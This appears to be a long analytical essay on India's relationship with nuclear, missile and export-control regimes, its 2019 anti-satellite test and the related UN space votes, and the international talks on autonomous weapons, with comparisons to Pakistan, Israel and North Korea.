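The best-known case of denial concerns cryogenic rocket engines, which burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen and get more thrust for the weight of their fuel than other engines. India needed one to put heavy communications satellites into high orbit. In 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) agreed to buy engines from the Russian agency Glavkosmos, along with the knowledge to build more. The United States objected that the sale would break the missile regime's guidelines, although neither India nor Russia was a member. In May 1992 the United States imposed two years of sanctions on both organisations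 under US law. Russia gave way in 1993 and agreed to sell only finished engines.

Sood considers the engines plainly civilian. The technical argument is good, because liquid hydrogen boils away, so crews have to load it shortly before launch, and that makes such an engine a poor choice for a missile. But the American suspicion also had some basis, since India had already used the first stage of the SLV-3, a civil satellite launcher, in its Agni missile. Patil and Vishwanathan trace the missile regime itself partly to American concern about the SLV-3's 1980 flight.

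ISRO then developed its own engine. Its new launcher first flew in 2001 with a Russian engine. The first Indian cryogenic engine failed in flight in April 2010, and the second succeeded in January 2014, more than 21 years after the sanctions. In the meantime, India paid the European company Arianespace to launch most of its heavy communications satellites. The full cost of the sanctions is hard to calculate because India would have spent money on engine development and foreign launches anyway, and its engineers might have needed many years even with Russian help.

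The denial of technology also changed opinion inside India. According to Sood, some of the country's nuclear scientists came to believe so firmly in self-reliance that they rejected any suggestion of buying foreign technology. When the government later tried to end the ban, it had to overcome their resistance as well as foreign objections.

### The nuclear deal of 2005–2008

India began to control its own exports more than a decade before the suppliers offered it anything in return. The government had learned that dual-use chemicals from Indian companies were reaching Iran and Iraq, where armies were using chemical weapons. It published a list of controlled chemicals in 1993, added nuclear and other goods in 1995 and combined them into a single list in 2000. A 2005 law extended the controls to brokers, goods in transit and the transfer of knowledge. India wanted such rules to work partly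 because China had helped Pakistan's nuclear and missile programmes with little hindrance from the existing groups. It was also opening its economy, and its companies wanted foreign technology.

On 18 July 2005, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would work towards full civil nuclear trade with India. Hibbs attributes the American offer mainly to China's growing power, which made a strong India useful to Washington. Critics thought the Bush administration wanted reactor orders for American companies. Sood rejects that view because talks on high-technology trade had been building up since the 1998 tests, through changes of government in both countries.

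In return, India agreed to separate its civil and military nuclear plants and put the civil ones under permanent safeguards. Its March 2006 plan covered 14 of the 22 power reactors it was running or building. Six of the 14 were already under safeguards or due to come under them because foreign suppliers had required it, so the deal added eight. India kept the other eight power reactors outside safeguards, along with its fast breeder reactors and the research reactors that made plutonium for weapons. Because the inspections would be permanent, India wanted a guarantee of fuel for the life of the reactors. It also reserved the right to take unspecified "corrective measures" if foreign supplies stopped.

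India also promised to continue its moratorium on testing, work towards a fissile material cut-off, help limit the spread of enrichment and reprocessing plants, and bring its export controls into line with those of the nuclear and missile groups. It agreed to sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access, though India's version is much narrower than the standard one. The moratorium and the support for a cut-off dated from 1998, but the separation plan, the protocol and the promise to follow the groups' lists were new.

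American law had to change as well. The Atomic Energy Act barred nuclear exports to a country in India's position unless all its nuclear activities were under safeguards. In December 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which let the president waive that condition for India but required trade to end if India tested again. Indian negotiators refused to make their testing moratorium legally binding, so the bilateral agreement, finished in July 2007, does not mention testing. Either government can end the agreement on one year's notice, so the United States can still respond to a test by withdrawing.

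The agreement nearly brought down Singh's government, which lost the support of its communist allies and narrowly won a vote of confidence in July 2008. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency approved India's safeguards agreement the next month. The deal still needed a waiver from the Nuclear Suppliers Group and final approval from the US Congress.

### How the suppliers agreed on a waiver

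The group's members met in late August 2008 but could not agree. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland wanted to attach conditions, chiefly that trade should stop if India tested a nuclear weapon and that nobody should sell it enrichment or reprocessing technology. India told the United States that it would not accept new constraints. The members met again in early September.

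American and Indian leaders called the six governments. On 5 September Pranab Mukherjee, the Indian foreign minister, publicly restated India's commitments, including the moratorium, and the six withdrew their objections. China had proposed no changes but had insisted that the others address the six governments' concerns. According to Sood, President Hu Jintao declined a call from Singh but took one from Bush, and the Chinese delegation then stayed away from the final session. Consensus requires only that nobody present objects, so the waiver passed in the early hours of 6 September. Congress gave its approval a month later.

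The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *India NSG Exemption* (2008) lets members sell India nuclear and dual-use goods for peaceful use in its safeguarded civil plants. Members notify one another of approved sales of trigger-list items, and they meet if any of them thinks circumstances call for consultation. An Indian nuclear test would be an obvious reason to meet, but it would not automatically end the exemption.

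### Three groups admit India

In 2010 the United States announced that it would support India's membership of all four groups. India applied to the missile regime in June 2015. Most members supported the application at their meeting in Rotterdam that October, but Italy blocked it. India was then prosecuting two Italian marines who had shot dead two fishermen off the coast of Kerala in 2012. The regime admits members by consensus, so Italy could veto India's application over a dispute unrelated to missiles. The two governments settled the dispute, and India joined in June 2016.

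India joined the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017, after matching its control lists to the group's, and joined the Australia Group the following month. Sanders-Zakre reported for the Arms Control Association that some critics objected to the Wassenaar decision because other members had been required to be parties to the NPT. Wassenaar's criteria mention the NPT only "where applicable", so members were free to admit India.

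India had once denounced such groups as instruments of neo-colonialism, but it had to change little to join them. None of the three groups limits what a member may build for itself. India had to control its exports, which it was already doing, and in return it gained a vote on future changes to the lists.

### What India gained

The waiver ended the fuel shortage. India signed nuclear cooperation agreements with about 15 countries, according to Patil and Vishwanathan, and imported uranium from suppliers including Kazakhstan and Canada. By 2013 Indian nuclear power stations were again running at about 80 per cent of capacity. In 2015 the Canadian company Cameco agreed to sell India about 3,000 tonnes of uranium over five years.

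India gained much less in reactors. It planned 12 with American and French companies, but Hibbs wrote in 2024 that none had materialised. The main obstacle was a 2010 Indian law that exposed suppliers to claims after an accident, which foreign companies considered far out of line with international practice. Russia accepted the risk and paid for expensive insurance, according to the EurAsian Times' *China's "Nuclear Veto" Remains India's Greatest NSG Obstacle*. Russia had been building two reactors at Kudankulam under an agreement older than the 1992 rule, and work on four more began there between 2017 and 2021.

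In late 2025 the Indian parliament passed the SHANTI Act, which clarifies the responsibilities of suppliers and operators and creates a tribunal for nuclear disputes. The government wants 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047, more than ten times the present level (Government of India, *69th GC of the IAEA India's National Statement*, 2025). Foreign companies may therefore still build the reactors that supporters of the deal expected, though the official plan stresses Indian designs.

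India's access to American technology also improved. About a quarter of American exports to India needed a Commerce Department licence in 2000, but fewer than 1 per cent did after 2009. In August 2018 the United States gave India a trade status that it had traditionally reserved for members of all four groups. Much of this improvement came from closer relations with Washington rather than from the groups' rules. The missile regime's guidelines, for instance, are the same for sales to members and non-members. Patil and Vishwanathan still expect membership to help in practice, because some countries' own laws restrict cooperation with non-members.

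The evidence that membership helped India export missiles is mixed. In January 2022 the Philippines agreed to buy the BrahMos, a cruise missile that India makes with Russia, for about $375 million, and the first batch arrived in April 2024. The export version has a range of about 290 kilometres, just below the regime's threshold, so India could have sold it without joining. Membership mattered more for the missiles that India keeps. As a member, Russia was not supposed to help a non-member build a longer-range missile. After India joined, the two countries began working to extend the BrahMos's range. Hibbs reports that some Western members that had supported India's entry criticised the project.

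### The blocked application

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the only one of the four groups that has not admitted India. The waiver already lets India buy fuel and reactors, so membership would mainly give it a say in the rules. India had a practical reason to want that say, because in 2011, less than three years after the waiver, the group decided without an Indian vote that its members should sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to parties to the NPT. Membership would also imply that the other suppliers accepted India as a responsible nuclear power. Hibbs adds that Narendra Modi's government wanted an achievement that would surpass the waiver, which the rival Congress party had won.

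India applied for membership on 10 May 2016, the day after declaring its adherence, and Pakistan applied nine days later. Sartaj Aziz, a senior Pakistani official, said openly that "our strategy was to apply after India did". Participants told Hibbs that China had encouraged Pakistan to apply.

Pakistan was less well prepared than India. Each of its Chinese-built power reactors is under safeguards, but it had not separated its civil and military programmes, as India had, or signed an Additional Protocol. It also had to overcome the damage to its reputation from Abdul Qadeer Khan, the scientist whose network had passed its enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistani commentators answer that India had misused foreign nuclear help first, in 1974. *The NSG's 'goose and gander' dilemma*, an opinion article in The News International, calls Pakistan a victim of double standards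 because only India received a waiver.

NSG members discussed India's application in Seoul on 23 and 24 June 2016. On the first day, Modi unsuccessfully appealed to Xi Jinping in person at a summit in Tashkent. The group decided only to keep discussing the participation of states outside the NPT, according to World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016).

China wanted the group to agree on criteria for all states outside the NPT before considering individual applications. It said the criteria should not discriminate and should keep the treaty as the cornerstone of the system. India wanted the group to judge it on its own record. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who later became head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, drafted criteria that India could have met quickly and Pakistan could have met in time. One government objected on procedural grounds, and others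 thought the draft favoured India.

The rules do not settle the dispute. In 2001 the group listed membership of the NPT or an equivalent treaty among the factors that members "should" consider, and the United States argued in 2011 that this did not make it a requirement. Indian writers also cite three countries that took part in the group before they were parties to the NPT. France helped to found the group 17 years before it joined the treaty, Japan had not yet ratified the treaty in 1975, and Argentina entered the group a year before it acceded to the treaty. These precedents support India's case less than they seem to, because the NPT's cut-off date allowed France its weapons, and Japan and Argentina had none. Admitting India would give a seat to a state whose weapons the treaty does not allow.

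China's own conduct makes it hard to believe that it is arguing for equal treatment on principle, though the argument itself is reasonable. When China joined the group in 2004, it said it would complete some existing nuclear projects in Pakistan. It has since built more reactors there, which Sood says it did not mention at the time. China maintains that older agreements cover them. Sood thinks China's real concern is status, since membership would stop India from being paired with Pakistan and bring it closer to China's own rank. A simpler explanation is that China was protecting an ally. India could block Pakistan permanently if it joined first, despite an American assurance in 2016 that it would judge Pakistan's application on its merits. Both motives lead to the same policy, and the public record does not show which matters more.

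China does not belong to any of the three groups that admitted India, which suggests that its veto kept India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But that group is the one most closely tied to the NPT, and Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Switzerland and Turkey also had reservations in 2016. Hibbs found in 2024 that several important suppliers in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific region did not want to admit India or Pakistan yet, though some supported India in public. As long as China objects, these suppliers can avoid stating their own opposition.

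### The application in 2026

India's application to the Nuclear Suppliers Group is still pending. The group has made no decision on membership since 2018, even though Jordan and Namibia, both non-nuclear members of the NPT, have also applied. Its fiftieth-anniversary meeting in Cape Town ended with a short statement that does not mention India or any other applicant (Department of International Relations and Cooperation, *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, 2025). Argentina's account of the group's work for the May 2026 review conference does not mention the applications either.

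India still receives statements of support for joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group. When Modi visited Slovakia in June 2026, its government reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to India's membership, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*, but this is not a promise to vote in favour. American officials told Hibbs that India had stopped pressing hard for early admission after 2017.

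Relations between India and China have improved. The Jakarta Post's *BRICS nations call for 'maximum restraint' in Middle East war* (2026) reports that Xi attended a summit in New Delhi in September 2026, his first visit to India since 2019. But the two countries' border dispute remains unresolved, and China has not publicly changed its position on the group. According to The EurAsian Times, the new liability law may help India's case with other suppliers but is unlikely to change China's position. The Loop's *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access* proposes technical criteria that would apply equally to India and Pakistan, which is close to what Grossi tried in 2016.

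### Israel follows the rules from outside

Unlike India, Israel belongs to none of the four groups. It nevertheless promised the United States in 1991 that it would follow the missile regime's guidelines, declared in 2004 that it adhered to the nuclear suppliers' guidelines, and bases its dual-use export controls on the Wassenaar lists. As a non-member, it has no vote on the lists, but it also does not have to answer members' questions about its nuclear programme. Sood expects Israel never to apply to the Nuclear Suppliers Group because it will not discuss whether it has nuclear weapons.

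A state that adheres to a regime without joining it can also loosen its controls easily. Patil and Vishwanathan report that Israel adopted strict controls on intrusion software in 2016 and later relaxed them. In 2019 it emerged that Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, had been used against human rights activists and journalists in India. Membership of Wassenaar might not have prevented the sale, since members decide on their own licences, but Israel would at least have had to discuss its policy with the other members.

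India and Israel chose differently mostly because their needs differed. India had a large civil nuclear industry that was running out of fuel, and it wanted other states to recognise its standing. Israel has no nuclear power stations, gets advanced arms from the United States and prefers that nobody raise its nuclear status.

### Did the waiver strengthen the rules or weaken them?

Supporters of the waiver can point out that India placed eight more reactors under inspection and, as a country able to export nuclear goods, agreed to follow the suppliers' guidelines. Hibbs, who is sceptical about admitting India now, accepts that the guidelines work better when more suppliers follow them. The earlier policy had also failed in its main aim, since 24 years of denial did not prevent the 1998 tests.

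Sood calls India's non-proliferation record "impeccable", which is fair for its exports, at least compared with Pakistan's, but not for its imports. India built its first device with goods it had received for peaceful use, and Hibbs describes decades of Indian purchases that defied the suppliers' guidelines.

Opponents argue that the waiver rewarded India for staying outside the NPT. India received most of the civil trade that the treaty offers its non-nuclear members, but kept its weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) still lists a "common, non-discriminatory standard" for transfers among its goals, although it made an exception for India. The exception gives developing states another complaint about the group's controls, in addition to those described in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025). The waiver also set no limit on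 India's production of weapon material, which Pakistan cites to defend its veto of the cut-off talks.

The timing of events only partly supports each side. India's export controls date from the 1990s, so the waiver did not create them, though India separated its plants and accepted the new inspections as part of the deal. China agreed in 2009 to build two more reactors in Pakistan, and Sood believes the waiver emboldened it. But China had been supplying Pakistan for years before 2008 and might have continued anyway. No state has left the NPT since the waiver, which suggests the worst fears were exaggerated.

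India's behaviour inside the three groups it has joined is harder to judge, because their discussions are confidential. One official from a supplier government told Hibbs that "India has been difficult" in the groups but gave no examples. A single anonymous remark is weak evidence, though Hibbs reports that other officials have similar doubts about whether India shares the groups' aims.

The deal's clearest weakness is that the suppliers gave India nearly everything of practical value they could offer at the outset, in 2008. When some of them suggested in 2016 that India should sign the test ban or stop making fissile material before becoming a member, India could refuse without losing much. It already had its fuel, and the suppliers cannot withdraw the waiver without a consensus, which any government friendly to India could block.

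## Space: testing a weapon first, then choosing which rules to accept

In March 2019, fourteen months after joining its third export-control group, India used a missile to destroy one of its own satellites. The groups' rules cover only exports, so they did not prohibit the test. There are far fewer rules on space weapons than on nuclear or chemical weapons. Governments are still debating what to ban, and India now takes part in that debate as a country that already has an anti-satellite weapon.

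### What the Outer Space Treaty leaves open

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit or stationing them elsewhere in space. States may use the Moon and other celestial bodies only for peaceful purposes, so they cannot build military bases or test weapons there. The rules are the same for every party, and all five middle powers have joined, including North Korea, which acceded in 2009.

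The Outer Space Treaty does not ban conventional weapons in orbit, missiles that pass through space or weapons fired at satellites from the ground. It also has no inspectors to check what a satellite carries. The lack of inspections became more pressing in February 2024, when US intelligence reported a new Russian space capability. Western governments suspect that Russia may be planning to put a nuclear weapon in orbit. That December the UN General Assembly reaffirmed the treaty's ban by 167 votes to 4, over Russian objections (Kuramitsu, 2024, *UN Reaffirms Outer Space Treaty*).

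### The test of March 2019

India's military research agency, DRDO, carried out the test on 27 March with an interceptor from its missile defence programme. The target was Microsat-R, a 750-kilogram military satellite launched that January, according to CSIS's *India Conducts Successful ASAT Test*. The interceptor carried no explosive warhead and destroyed the satellite by colliding with it. A first attempt in February had failed (Set 2019, *India's Space Power*). Only the United States, Russia and China had shown a comparable ability before.

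The collision took place about 282 kilometres up. At that height the atmosphere slows fragments, and most soon fall and burn up. China's 2007 test had destroyed a satellite at 865 kilometres and produced more than 3,000 trackable fragments, many of which are still in orbit. The United States had hit a satellite at about 247 kilometres in 2008.

India's foreign ministry promised on the day of the test that any debris would fall back to earth "within weeks", in answers reproduced as *Frequently Asked Questions on Mission Shakti, India's Anti-Satellite Missile test* (Consulate General of India, Shanghai, 2019). That was too optimistic, because the collision threw some fragments much higher than the target. NASA's head said a few days later that 24 pieces had risen above the orbit of the International Space Station. American trackers eventually catalogued about 130 fragments, most of which came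 down within months, though the last stayed up until 2022. Set judges that the test was not irresponsible, given how little debris it made and how soon that debris would fall. This is fair if the test is compared with China's, though Set was writing when some fragments were still in orbit.

The ministry said the test was mainly meant to protect India's satellites and was not directed against any country. *Anti-Satellite Missile* (DRDO, 2020) describes the purpose as deterrence, because another country would hesitate to attack Indian satellites if India could destroy that country's satellites in return. Set considers China the clearest motive, despite the official statements. The Chinese test of 2007 was unexpected and showed that India's large satellite fleet was vulnerable. Prime Minister Narendra Modi also stressed status, telling Indians in *Speech by Prime Minister on "Mission Shakti"*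 (Consulate General of India, Shanghai, 2019) that their country had established itself as a "global space power".

Foreign governments reacted mildly to the test. China and Russia were cautiously neutral, and the US State Department largely accepted India's account of the debris. After India's nuclear tests of 1974 and 1998, other states had cut off supplies or imposed sanctions. This time India had broken no treaty or supply agreement, and its relations with the United States were much closer.

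### Did India test to get in before a ban?

Some Indian strategists draw another reason for testing from the NPT, whose cut-off date favoured states that had already tested. If governments ever banned anti-satellite weapons on similar terms, India would want to have tested first. Set makes a version of this argument, writing that international regimes tend to favour early movers and that having a capability differs from demonstrating it. ISAS's *Decoding India's Strategic Weapons Capabilities* (2019) also connects the test with India's place in future talks on space weapons, and notes that India used the same code name, Shakti, for its 1998 nuclear tests.

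The best official evidence is in the foreign ministry's list of answers, where the ministry said India expected to help draft the law on space weapons "in its capacity as a major space faring nation with proven space technology". India also carried out the test during the final session of a UN expert group to which it belonged. The group was discussing what a binding treaty to prevent an arms race in space might contain.

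India's choice of method is also consistent with the argument. It could have flown the interceptor close to a satellite without hitting it, which would have produced much of the same technical data and no debris. The ministry raised this alternative itself but said only that India had used the technology it had developed. A government that wanted undeniable proof of its capability would have preferred a collision, but so would one that wanted to deter China.

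Other evidence suggests that a possible ban was not the main reason. The project appears to have received approval in 2016, before the UN set up the expert group, and the failure in February suggests that the date depended on when the interceptor was ready. No ban was close in 2019. The expert group ended without an agreed report, and the United States opposed the main proposal, a draft treaty from Russia and China. Set notes that the draft would still have allowed weapons fired at satellites from the ground, so it would not have barred India's interceptor.

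China's 2007 test only partly explains India's decision to test. In 2012 the head of DRDO told the magazine India Today that India had the necessary components but would not destroy a satellite, because of the debris. China had tested five years earlier, so something else must have changed by 2016. It may have been the new government's interest in status, progress in missile defence or concern about future rules. Critics in India suspected an electoral motive, since the test came two weeks before voting began in a general election. Set rejects this as the main cause, arguing that Indian military research is largely insulated from elections. This argument is persuasive for the project as a whole, but less so for Modi's decision to announce the result in person during the campaign.

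For the NPT, historians can read the secret notes in which Indian officials discussed their reasons, but nobody has published similar papers about the 2019 test. The public record is good evidence that India wanted a say in future rules and saw the test as a way to get one, but only weak evidence that India tested because it feared a ban.

Later events have made the strategists' argument look stronger. Three years after India's test, the United States began a campaign against destructive tests, and India would have met far more opposition if it had first tested after that. But testing early gave India no legal advantage, only a practical one, because the campaign's pledge has no cut-off date and would bind countries in the same way whether or not they have tested.

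### The votes on missile tests and on weapons in orbit

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites, scattering more than 1,500 trackable fragments. In April 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from the earth, and asked other governments to do the same. The UN General Assembly endorsed the idea on 7 December by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. India and Pakistan abstained, Israel and South Africa voted in favour, and China and Russia voted against (UN General Assembly, *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing*, 2022).

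North Korea did not vote, which was unusual because it normally opposes American resolutions. According to *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (Sooi, 2023), a Secure World Foundation study of governments' positions, North Korea had earlier joined China, Russia and others in calling such a pledge a step in the right direction.

India said the resolution did not deal with the main problem, an arms race in space, which needed a binding and verifiable treaty covering all threats. It shared the concern about debris but thought the UN committee on the peaceful uses of outer space should handle it. Pakistan objected that the text covered only one type of weapon and only its testing, leaving states free to develop, produce and deploy it. Pakistani diplomats did not mention India in the reasons Sooi records, but the objection is similar to their complaint about a fissile material cut-off,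 since a halt to tests would leave India with a proven weapon and Pakistan with none.

Israel gave up little with its vote. It has never tested such a weapon, and the resolution does not limit the missile defence interceptors from which a state could develop one. By October 2023, 37 states had made the pledge themselves, but Israel was not among them.

The 2025 votes mostly concerned a different danger, weapons placed in orbit. Since 2020 the Assembly had adopted its general resolution against an arms race in space without a vote. In 2025 the United States requested a vote, and the United Nations reported that the resolution passed by 177 to 2, with Israel and the United States against. Israel also joined the United States and Ukraine in opposing a resolution on transparency, which passed by 173 to 3. India and Pakistan did not vote against or abstain on either resolution.

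The members were more divided over two Russian resolutions. The first encourages states to pledge not to be the first to place weapons in space, and urges talks based on the Russian-Chinese draft treaty. It passed by 123 votes to 52. The second, on further practical measures, passed by 121 to 50, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). India voted for the first and said it had traditionally supported the second, but asked for a separate vote on one paragraph in each because of what it called "non-consensual language". Pakistan endorsed the pledge in a joint statement with Russia in May 2019, two months after India's test. Israel was one of only four states to vote against the first version of the pledge resolution, in 2014.

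Britain has led a third effort, on responsible behaviour in space. In 2021 India voted against a paragraph asking a working group to take stock of the existing rules, and Israel and Pakistan abstained, according to a United Nations summary. In 2025 Pakistan abstained in committee on a British text that kept the subject on the agenda. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025), Pakistan's delegate argued that the text dealt with behaviour but ignored capabilities. The delegate also argued that without criteria anyone could check, governments would use the word "irresponsible" for political ends.

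In October 2026 Russia proposed that UN members go beyond a political pledge and accept domestic and international legal obligations not to place any weapons in space, RIA Novosti reported.

### A binding treaty or a voluntary pledge

India officially calls for a binding, verifiable treaty that is acceptable to all and negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament. It repeated this position in *India's Explanation of Vote (Post-Voting)* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025). According to Sooi, its delegates have argued that a treaty gives a stronger guarantee that states will comply. India has some reason to distrust softer commitments, since the nuclear powers still have their weapons nearly sixty years after promising in the NPT to negotiate on disarmament.

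A pledge covering only missile tests would also affect India and China differently, because it would restrict the only anti-satellite weapon India has demonstrated but leave China several alternatives. Set describes China as developing lasers, cyber weapons and possibly orbital weapons, while India's other anti-satellite projects were still at the research stage in 2019. A comprehensive treaty could also limit China's alternatives.

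One could object that India gives up nothing by asking for a treaty, because none is near. The Conference on Disarmament remains deadlocked, and India could veto any text it disliked there. France, Britain and the United States reject the Russian-Chinese draft because it neither defines a weapon in space nor provides a reliable way to check compliance. Their objections are serious because a satellite that can approach another to repair it can also damage it. A UN working group on an arms race in space is now discussing the subject, but its chair told the United Nations in October 2025 that its mandate is only to submit recommendations. The prospects for a treaty may have worsened since then. The retired Indian colonel D. P. K. Pillay writes in *Rules about LAWS*, a 2026 opinion article in the Hindustan Times, that the United States has admitted to positioning weapons in space.

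India's conduct also weakens its case. It has kept its halt to nuclear testing voluntary. It votes for Russia's voluntary pledge on weapons in orbit and calls it a useful first step, but it did not support the voluntary pledge on missile tests. In all three cases, India chose the option that left it freer to use the capabilities it had or might want.

A Chinese representative told Sooi that objecting to the 2022 resolution preserved the option of testing, which has value as a deterrent, and did not mean that China planned another test. India's abstention also preserves that option, though Indian diplomats have not said so. India has not destroyed another satellite since 2019, so the pledge would probably change its behaviour little for now.

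India also had diplomatic reasons to abstain. A representative of another non-aligned state told Sooi that some members of the movement saw the resolution as a way to penalize India, China and Russia politically for their tests. The United States had carried out its own tests before it proposed a halt. That order of events is familiar to Indian diplomats who remember the NPT, although this time India had also tested before the halt. Sooi thinks India could support a future version of the resolution, since India says it remains open to voluntary norms, but the five space texts of 2025 did not include such a version.

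### Two clubs for the Moon

India has been more willing to accept voluntary rules for civil space activity. It signed the American-led Artemis Accords in June 2023, during Modi's state visit to Washington. Israel had signed in January 2022. Pakistan's space agency agreed in October 2023 to join the rival International Lunar Research Station, a base that China and Russia plan to build near the Moon's south pole. South Africa had joined a few weeks before.

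Signatories of the Accords agree to be open about their plans, use compatible equipment where possible, help astronauts in distress, register the objects they launch and share scientific data. They also agree to limit long-lasting debris from civil missions, but the Accords do not mention missile tests, so India could sign without giving up anything military.

Two clauses are more controversial. Under one, extracting resources from the Moon does not in itself count as claiming territory, which the Outer Space Treaty forbids. The other provides for "safety zones" around a country's operations, where others are expected to coordinate their activities with it. Critics fear the first countries to arrive could use these zones to keep others away from the best sites, such as those with ice. In 2019, India had called space "the common heritage of humankind", a phrase developing countries have often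 used to argue for sharing its resources. India nevertheless signed a text that American officials had drafted without its involvement.

A decade earlier, India had cared more about who wrote the rules. It resisted a voluntary European code of conduct for space partly because the Europeans had drafted it before consulting others. The Accords came with better prospects of cooperation. On the day of Modi's visit, India and the United States announced that they would send an Indian astronaut to the International Space Station. Shubhanshu Shukla flew there in June 2025 on a commercial American mission, for which India paid. The next month India launched NISAR, a large radar satellite built jointly with NASA. The two agencies had agreed on the project in 2014, so it was not a reward for signing the Accords. The rocket that launched it used a kind of engine that the United States had once stopped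 Russia from teaching India to build.

Israel's gains are similar. In 2023 NASA agreed to launch ULTRASAT, an Israeli space telescope. The United States and Israel had worked together in space for decades, so Israel might have got the launch without the Accords.

Pakistan had less to offer a partner and arguably gained more. It has no satellite launcher of its own, and a Chinese mission carried its first lunar satellite, the small ICUBE-Q, to the Moon in May 2024. In February 2025 China agreed to train Pakistani astronauts and take one to its space station, and a Pakistani rover is due to travel on a later Chinese lunar mission. Here too, joining the lunar station project was only part of the cause, since China had offered to carry ICUBE-Q before Pakistan joined. Members of that project sign agreements with the Chinese space agency on the work they will contribute, instead of endorsing general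 principles.

A Russian expert whom Sooi interviewed called this division a "Balkanization" of international governance, and blamed the American practice of leading first and recruiting others afterwards. China recruits partners for its own project similarly, and the two powers have since formed rival groups on AI. The division in space is incomplete, because neither group forbids its members to join the other, and Thailand has joined both.

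The same expert predicted that India might vote for the next resolution on missile tests because it wanted to join American space projects. India's record since then gives little support to the idea that membership changes votes. In November 2025, more than two years after signing the Accords, India voted for Russia's resolution on weapons in orbit, which the United States opposed.

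## Autonomous weapons and military AI: shifting positions in an unfinished negotiation

India tested its anti-satellite weapon before governments had agreed on any ban. Many armies are likewise building and buying autonomous weapons while diplomats argue about what to prohibit. India and Pakistan have both brought artificial intelligence into their forces and take part in the talks, but Pakistan wants a binding treaty and India has resisted one.

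### What the negotiators are trying to define

According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), an autonomous weapon uses its sensors to select and attack a target without a person choosing that target. A person may still decide where and when to launch it. The Israeli-made Harpy, an early example, circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives into the transmitter. Its crew chooses the area but not the particular radar. With modern AI, such weapons can also select targets that are harder to recognise, such as a type of vehicle or a person.

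Governments have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. Iran gave this as one reason for abstaining on the first UN General Assembly resolution about them, according to the record of the *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023). A wide definition would cover loitering munitions (drones that wait over an area and then crash into a target) and air-defence systems that armies already own, while a narrow one might cover only weapons that nobody plans to build. Military AI is a broader subject, including software that sorts intelligence, plans supplies or suggests targets to a human. The General Assembly deals with it in a separate resolution.

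### A forum in which every member has a veto

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties, including India, Pakistan, Israel and South Africa but not North Korea. The parties decide by consensus, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, moved the work to a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2017 and adopted 11 guiding principles in 2019.

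The convention's history with landmines shows why governments care which forum they negotiate in. In the 1990s its parties could agree only to restrict anti-personnel mines, so Canada and other governments negotiated a complete ban elsewhere and finished it in 1997. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have stayed out of that ban. But India accepted the convention's weaker protocol on mines, and in 2023 its delegate praised the protocol for taking account of states' "legitimate defence requirements". India can veto a text inside the convention, but it cannot stop others from agreeing to one elsewhere, even if it refuses to sign, as it learned when the test ban moved to New York in 1996.

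### What each government wants

Pakistan called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2013, before the convention's members began their talks, and it still seeks binding limits. It argues that people must keep meaningful control over these weapons, according to the analyst Sahar Khan in APLN's *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*. A ban would also limit a competition with India that Pakistan is likely to lose. Pakistan has less money for military AI, and Khan describes its army's investments as mainly an effort to counter India's growing technological advantage. Pakistan's veto in the cut-off talks also protects its position against India, but by blocking a treaty.

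Without waiting for a treaty, however, Pakistan's air force has set up AI research centres, and in February 2026 it completed an exercise in which crewed aircraft operated with strike drones and loitering munitions.

India chaired the expert group's first session in 2017. According to Khan, it resists categorical bans and prefers flexible, non-binding norms under existing humanitarian law, the body of rules on how armies may fight. It also opposes negotiations outside the convention. The retired colonel D. P. K. Pillay defends this position in the Hindustan Times, arguing that separate talks produce bans the main military powers ignore. But Pillay also wants India to help write the rules, so that it does not spend decades negotiating exceptions later, as it did with nuclear trade. Pillay writes in a personal capacity, though the foreign ministry reasoned similarly about space weapons in 2019.

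Like Pakistan, India has moved ahead with the technology. It created a Defence AI Council under the defence minister in 2019 and has since adopted AI-assisted surveillance and tested loitering munitions.

Israel opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons. It exports drones and loitering munitions, so a ban could deprive it of sales as well as weapons. Its diplomats have argued in Geneva that existing law is sufficient and that autonomy can make attacks more precise. Russia made much the same case at the 2023 meeting, where its delegate said autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators.

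North Korea has no seat in the convention's talks and can oppose new rules only in the General Assembly. In November 2026 it boasted of a new torpedo system that uses AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

### How they voted

The First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, includes every UN member. It votes on each draft resolution in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes again in December. Totals in the table show votes for, votes against and abstentions.

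| Resolution | Total | India | Pakistan | Israel | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 (committee) | 164–5–8 | Against | For | Abstained | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166–3–15 | Abstained | For | Abstained | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164–6–7 | Probably for | Probably for | Against | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, October 2026 | 163 for, 5 against | Not against | Not against | Against | Against |
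| Military AI, 2024 (committee) | 165–2–6 | Probably for | Probably for | Probably for | Against |
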